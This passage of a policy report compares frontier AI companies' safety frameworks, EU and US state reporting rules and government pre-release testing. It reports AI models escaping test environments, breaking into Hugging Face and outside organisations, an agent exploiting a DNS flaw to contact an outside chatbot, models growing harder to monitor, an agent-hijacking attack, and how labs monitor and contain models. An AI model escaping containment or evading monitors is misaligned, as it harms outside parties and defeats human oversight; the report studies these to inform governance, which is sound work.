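|---|---|---|---|
| When it reports or tests | A system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months | Published findings with each frontier release | Regular early-warning tests, meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold |
| Thresholds | Known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and automated AI research, plus an exploratory approach to misalignment |
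| What follows if a model crosses one | The company maintains the protections it has planned, and reports on the risk | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | A safety case, which the company must find adequate before general release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
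| How the rules change | The same two people propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, with a public change log | OpenAI calls it a "living document" and announced a rewrite in August 2026 | The company revises it in light of research and experience |

The companies differ most in what they promise to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic used to promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay highly capable models, meaning those that could automate AI research, if it has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.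 The policy lets the company decide whether to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most.

OpenAI's rule sounds stricter, because a model at the High level can't be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on an online forum, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce any change.

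OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on compute thresholds, unlike its Preparedness Framework. A company can reasonably keep two sets of definitions, but readers need to know which document a given promise comes from.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI changed its procedure in the second half of 2026, after several of its models caused trouble before release. A limited number of staff had begun to use one of these models, which was trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

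The more serious case also occurred in July. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An assessment on the day of release would not have helped in either case.

OpenAI set out its new system on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the system has three stages, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

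During research, OpenAI uses safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment. Software monitors everything the models produce. If the software detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job and alerts the security team.

OpenAI next lets its staff use the model, a step it calls a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it would behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

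Before general release, the company runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and publishes a system card. Outsiders test the most capable models. Staff also go back over the alerts from the period of internal use. This is sensible because weeks of real work can expose faults that tests would miss.

Accountability for the reviews is the weak point. The board's safety committee oversees all three stages, but the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions, so it is unclear how often the group will do so.

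#### The pause

The new system also drew on a pause in September. On September 20, an AI agent working on a training task involving search found a flaw in the way OpenAI had set up DNS, the service that matches internet names to addresses. The agent used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

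The monitoring worked fairly well here, and most of the delay came after a person was already looking. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Someone still has to give that order, so the automatic shutdown is probably the more important fix. The precautions also require a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of the company's computing.

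#### Safety cases

Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring surprises.

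In a safety case, unlike a pile of test results, every piece of evidence has to support a stated claim. Suppose Heron's developer wants its staff to use the version that is good at hacking. Its claim might be that this won't lead to an attack on anyone outside the company. One argument would be that the model has no route to the internet, supported by a month of failed attempts to find one. A second would be that monitors would catch an attack in time, supported by results from staged attacks. A reviewer can then see what would weaken the case. If the staged attacks were much cruder than anything Heron would try, the second argument fails and the company is relying on the first alone.

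### Grades for the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI examined what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

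Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Governance had the largest gap, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. These should be the easiest faults to fix, because appointing an auditor or a risk executive requires no advance in AI research. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks.

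The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well despite breaking detailed promises, while a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, regulators also have to work from the written commitments, and the researchers found many too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which may even give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

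### How assessments go wrong

#### Moving the threshold

A company can avoid crossing a threshold by rewriting it. Anthropic's change log is the best evidence on this because it describes the company's revisions in detail.

In March 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for automated research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that set these thresholds. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

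The company narrowed the second test again in July, so that it counts only an acceleration in overall AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the speed of research, but this no longer counts towards the threshold.

Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this has proved hard to define. It also added a separate threshold for misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, which covers some of the danger from less capable models. Both points are fair. But Anthropic raised the threshold for automated research substantially, just as it was finding it difficult to say that its models were below the old one.

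The timing of a smaller change raises the same doubt. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company said that the weapons threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

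The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that if it stopped while less careful companies went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. GovAI accepts part of this, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. That is a good reason to drop a promise early, but a weaker defence for a company that benefited from the promise for more than two years and withdrew it when keeping it was about to require sacrifices.

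OpenAI also announced its rewrite just after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company explained that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. In this case, the company still applied the old threshold to Astra two weeks later and found that the model had crossed it.

Thresholds have to change as people learn more. A developer could make the changes easier to trust by applying the old thresholds to any model already in testing, and by publishing the next generation's results under both the old and new thresholds.

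#### Thin evidence

Even with a fixed threshold, a company may lack the evidence to tell whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but it based that judgment partly on the same tests.

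More capable models make this problem worse. A test is good evidence of safety when every model fails it, but provides almost no information once every model passes. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying on subjective assessments for automated research, which it supported with its report on sabotage risk. OpenAI's long-task model had the opposite problem. It did well enough on the existing tests, then failed in ways they did not cover.

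#### Deadlines

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late and said the delay had allowed better work. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

Three days hardly matters, and rushed tests are a danger, but with a new generation every ten weeks, two or more can arrive in six months. Anthropic now relies on system cards to cover those releases, and a company has to finish each card in time for a launch that its sales staff and competitors are also watching. A late test can delay a launch only if someone has the authority to move the date. The EU Code's division of responsibilities would help if the person checking the tests could take the problem to the board without going through the executive who set the date.

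Both companies say they slow down when they need to. OpenAI can cite the September pause and an earlier one in August, when it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. An outsider would need to see the unredacted evidence to check that claim. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information.

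## Reporting to a regulator: the European Union and the US states

Most of the leading companies have agreed to send the European Union's AI Office a full assessment of each new frontier model around the time they release it, so at least one outside body sees the unredacted evidence. US states rely mainly on publication, which lets anyone read a developer's report, but only after the developer has removed whatever it considers too sensitive.

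### What European law requires

In CSET's summary, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate severe risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against hacking and physical theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, developers of all general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request.

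The Code of Practice gives the details, such as what a company has to write down and when. Regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

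Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show in some other way that it meets them. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, and tells non-signatories such as Meta to expect more requests for information and to answer in more detail.

### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a safety framework, explains how a company manages severe risks across all its models. The Safety and Security Model Report applies that framework to a particular model.

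The Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the Framework to set measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier needs and estimate when one of the company's models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached.

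Those estimates could be very useful to a regulator. If a company expects to have a much stronger hacking model by spring, the AI Office can spend the winter finding people who know how to test it. The company must keep the Framework up to date and formally review it at least once a year, including whether staff have followed it.

The Model Report is closer to a system card, but it contains more of the raw evidence. It must include:

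- how the developer built the model, how it differs from earlier ones, and how people use it, including to develop or test other models;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the testers ran them, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each;
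- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the company didn't use one; and
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples let the AI Office check a company's interpretation of its own results, but five samples can easily miss infrequent misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, a sample of five has only a 23% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample, and the Office should do so routinely for the most dangerous abilities.

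#### The timetable for one model

Suppose the company that makes Heron has signed the Code, is new to the process, and plans to release the model on 15 January 2027. Its deadlines would be:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 FLOP.
2. It approves its Framework within four weeks of that notice, and no later than 1 January. The AI Office gets the full text within five business days of approval.
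3. It submits the Model Report by 15 January.
4. It submits an updated report by mid-July, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies or a change to Heron requires an update sooner. Each update goes to the AI Office within five business days of the company approving it.

If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can meet the third deadline, 15 January, with an interim report and send the full one by 5 February, 15 business days later. The interim report has to explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results behind that judgement. Heron could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees most of the evidence.

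The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the Model Report, or even to read it, before the model goes on sale, so even a report submitted on time does not delay a release. An American drug company, by contrast, has to wait for approval before selling a new drug. The Model Report is better understood as a record that a regulator can use later to find out what the company believed at the time of release and why.

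#### Who reads it

Companies send their legal notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission set up to keep such documents confidential. Soares reports that the AI Office's AI safety team has 38 people. The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request documents for them.

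The public sees much less than the regulator does. A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and it can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. Outside researchers who might notice a bad test therefore depend on what the company chooses to put in its system card.

### From compliance dialogues to fines

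For the first year, the AI Office could ask companies for information but couldn't punish them for refusing. It spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed with developers how to improve their risk assessments. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue, perhaps more intensively, once its enforcement powers began. Its account gives no example of a company changing its practice as a result, so it is hard to know how much they achieved.

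Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and answers, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before using any of these powers. If the company offers to fix a severe risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

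The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, ignores a required measure or refuses access to its model. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to cooperate, but the article doesn't include one.) If Heron's developer had a worldwide annual turnover of $2 billion, it could face a fine of up to $60 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

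The Commission has limited power to order safety improvements. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it can tell a company to comply with the duties on documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, but not with the four safety duties. To require new safeguards, it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about a severe risk, so a worrying Model Report wouldn't be enough on its own. The Commission could still fine the company for breaching its safety duties, or restrict the model where necessary and appropriate, but either would be a drastic response to a problem such as a weak filter.

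### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. More than 30 companies around the world received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, but a spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

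Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks they show that the AI Office expects companies to have finished their preparations, including checking whether their models carry systemic risk, writing the documentation, and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties.

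Asking many companies at once was a good way to start. It gives the AI Office a baseline for comparing them and does not reveal whether any one of them is under suspicion. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, each request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers. A company can have lawyers reply for it but remains responsible for what they write.

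#### Questions about the summer's incidents

In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about its July disclosure that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

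*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) later gave more detail on the Commission's questions, citing a Commission spokesperson. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

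That last question is the most relevant to the next generation of models. The Code already gives less readable model reasoning as an example of what a company might disclose in a Model Report. The companies' reports may have said too little about it, or the models concerned may not have been on sale yet.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

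The Commission may have trouble making a case because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such escapes, and legal experts have doubted that it does. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

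If the sceptics are right, Europe's reporting system has a serious gap. OpenAI never planned to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so it would never have had to send the AI Office a Model Report on it. The Code's Framework covers development as well as sale, and signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. But a voluntary promise is a weak basis for a fine if the Act exempts the activity. Whatever the Commission decides about these two companies, it should soon clarify whether the Act covers unreleased models, because developers will already be testing the next generation.

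### Three American state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois all let the state act against a large developer that breaks the rules in its own published framework. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
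|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Nearly identical to California's | Large frontier developers |
| Published framework | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
| Risk assessment and reports at release | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Much the same as California's | Large developers must assess and reduce their models' risks |
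| Outside review | Large developers disclose whether they used it | Large developers disclose whether they used it | Required |

California's law requires a company's framework to cover, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate before a release, protects the weights from theft, and handles the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This rule should lead companies to disclose changes like Anthropic's revision of its threshold for automated research.

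Developers publish basic facts with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's summary of its risk assessments must also include the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The company can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it explains in general terms what it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years.

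No California agency has to review either document. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries about internal use and reports of serious incidents, while the company publishes the release report on its website. A journalist or a competitor may be the first person outside the company to read it carefully. More people can look for mistakes than under the European system, but they can't ask to see the test results behind a summary.

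The fines are also far smaller than Europe's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation. For any large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and for Heron it would be 0.05%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. But a $1 million fine alone won't persuade a developer to delay a launch if each day of delay would cost more than that.

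### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how California should implement S.B. 53, makes the best case for the American approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that regulating too early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm.

They argue that the first law should produce the evidence for later ones. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose their reasoning. Government bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true and their precautions work. Legislators can use the results to write more specific rules, and other governments can learn from California's experience.

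Legislatures risk acting too early. If one had copied Anthropic's March 2025 threshold for automated research into law, within a year the company would have found it hard to apply. Disclosure has also produced useful evidence. SaferAI could compare 12 companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them, and outsiders know how Anthropic's thresholds have changed because the company keeps a public log.

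But disclosure rules don't require a company to be safe. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

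Suppose Heron's framework promises a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. Heron installs one, publicly reports that its testers got past it in an afternoon, and releases the model anyway. It has probably complied with S.B. 53, as long as its framework didn't promise that the filter would be effective. A more cautious company could be fined if it promised an excellent filter and delivered one that was good but fell short of that promise.

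ARI's objection is largely correct about American law, because the states let companies decide how much risk reduction is enough. It would be too sweeping if applied to Europe. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate severe risks, and signatories to the Code may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and ways around the safeguards. If Heron's developer had signed the Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable when the filter fails in an afternoon.

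But the company still writes the criteria for "acceptable". The AI Office can reject a poor justification only if it has the expertise to find the flaw and is willing to face a large company in court. So far it has asked questions, and nobody has yet enforced Europe's legal standard of adequacy.

The "verify" part of the Carnegie argument is also the less developed part in both places. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Singer and colleagues likewise say that California must strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. S.B. 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney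 general needs a way to find out whether a statement is false.

Gathering evidence first works best when harms are frequent and small enough to learn from. It works badly for biological attacks, because the decisive evidence might be an attack itself. The Carnegie report says that some risks that were hypothetical when S.B. 53 passed are now documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission. For cyberattacks, at least, legislators already have much of the evidence they were waiting for.

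Lawmakers could reasonably keep the disclosure approach for automated research, where even Anthropic struggles to define the danger, and start requiring adequate safeguards for weapons and cyberattacks. The law could leave the choice of technology to developers and require any model with a given dangerous ability to have safeguards that withstand a set amount of effort by skilled testers. A regulator could adjust that amount as attacks improve. Heron's filter would fail such a test, and the company would have to fix it before release instead of only reporting the result.

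## Government testing before release

A government can confirm a developer's claim that its filters withstand attack only by attacking them itself, preferably before the model goes on sale. Two governments do this regularly. In the United States, CAISI has tested unreleased models since 2024, and in 2026 the White House added a classified process led by the National Security Agency (NSA). UK AISI does similar work in Britain. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily.

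### How the testing works

The government and the developer first agree on terms. The government wants to see the model early enough to influence the release, and the developer wants to protect its secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release.

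They then have to decide where the model will run. If testers send their questions to the developer's servers, the weights stay with the developer, but the company could in principle read every question, which is a problem when the questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons. Running the model in a government facility protects the questions but creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

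Testers need versions of a model with and without safeguards, because a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. If a model refuses all 200 hacking tasks in a test, but a version without safeguards completes 120 of them, the testers know that public safety depends on the safeguards. They can then try to break those safeguards in the version customers will get. NIST says developers frequently give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards.

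The tests focus on what *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls demonstrable risks, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Testers prefer unpublished tasks, because a model may have trained on public ones. Governments can also contribute expertise that companies lack. Specialists at a weapons laboratory know which steps in making a nerve agent stop most amateurs, and they can check whether a model helps with those steps. CAISI draws on such specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the federal government.

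Testers report their findings to the developer, which may be the most useful part of the exercise. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI worked together on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST reports that both companies described security improvements they made as a result. OpenAI described improvements to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws in it and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

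The public learns much less than the developer does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. People expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI development when the Trump administration took over and renamed it. But it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

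On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If it did all of them after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month.

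Forty evaluations is a respectable number for a voluntary programme, but NIST's announcement gives no results. It also omits how long the tests took, how many found a serious problem, and whether any company delayed a release because of one. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the typical evaluation was a thorough investigation or a few days of automated tests.

CAISI's position also became less certain within a month. The Commerce Department had made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the president later assigned the most sensitive tests to other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the president's order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. They expected CAISI to keep evaluating models, but it was no longer clear whether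 CAISI could publish its findings.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave the agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark for cyberattack ability and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", the models that reach the benchmark's threshold.

Developers don't have to hand over a model, but the NSA can label it without their consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn the result. This probably matters more for models already on sale, since the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

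The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body like NIST. The NSA is an obvious choice technically because its staff attack and defend computer networks, but it also has a use for models that are good at hacking. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is therefore not a neutral judge of how dangerous such a model is or who else should have it.

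#### Thirty days

The order lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic released its last two generations ten weeks apart, so a 90-day review of the first could still have been running when the second came out.

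#### Trusted partners

Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before the public does, so that they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If Heron can break into the software that runs water plants, and everyone gets Heron at the same time, the plants' engineers have to find the flaws faster than criminals do. A head start of a few weeks would help the engineers a great deal. Early access is the best part of the order because it improves security even if the testers learn nothing new about the model.

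Early access is also worth money, and nobody has published rules for who gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose their own partners for their cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July 2026 CNBC report that the companies' partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary.

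The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what an organisation does, which would be easy to adopt. A rule that a partner must run essential services and be able to repair its own software would give an attacker no useful information and would let a small electricity company see whether it qualified.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington the next day to discuss it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration had no plans to let anyone else read it.

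Some of its contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither of those terms clearly.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.
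- Companies should submit a model that is as close as possible to the version they will launch.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

If that last limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan believes, the framework would partly cover internal use, which most published AI rules handle badly. Heron's developer could not then let its engineers work freely with the version that is good at hacking while the government was still examining it.

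Leading companies also helped to write the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The request is reasonable, but smaller developers had no comparable chance to comment on rules that may one day apply to them.

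#### The argument over secrecy

Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, says a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who wants fewer rules, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, says people should be able to see and question the oversight. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

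The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government sent it 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce the key documents.

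The administration hasn't fully explained its reasons in public, but there is a serious security case for some secrecy. Publishing the benchmark would help attackers and let developers train to the test, and it could also show a rival government how good American tools are. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments have long controlled such goods, and officials don't normally publish everything they know about them.

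That case applies only to one part of the framework, the benchmark, which the order said should be classified. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which agency leads a review, how a company can challenge a mistake, or what happens if the testers are still worried on day 30. The government could publish those procedures now, along with a list of the models it has reviewed and the risks it tested for. A hospital buying an AI model currently has no official way to find out whether the government has reviewed it.

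### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and the leading laboratories have let it test models before release since then, though it has no power to demand access. The institute's researchers test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons, and look for ways around a model's safeguards. They pass their findings to the developer and publish some of them. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute works with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

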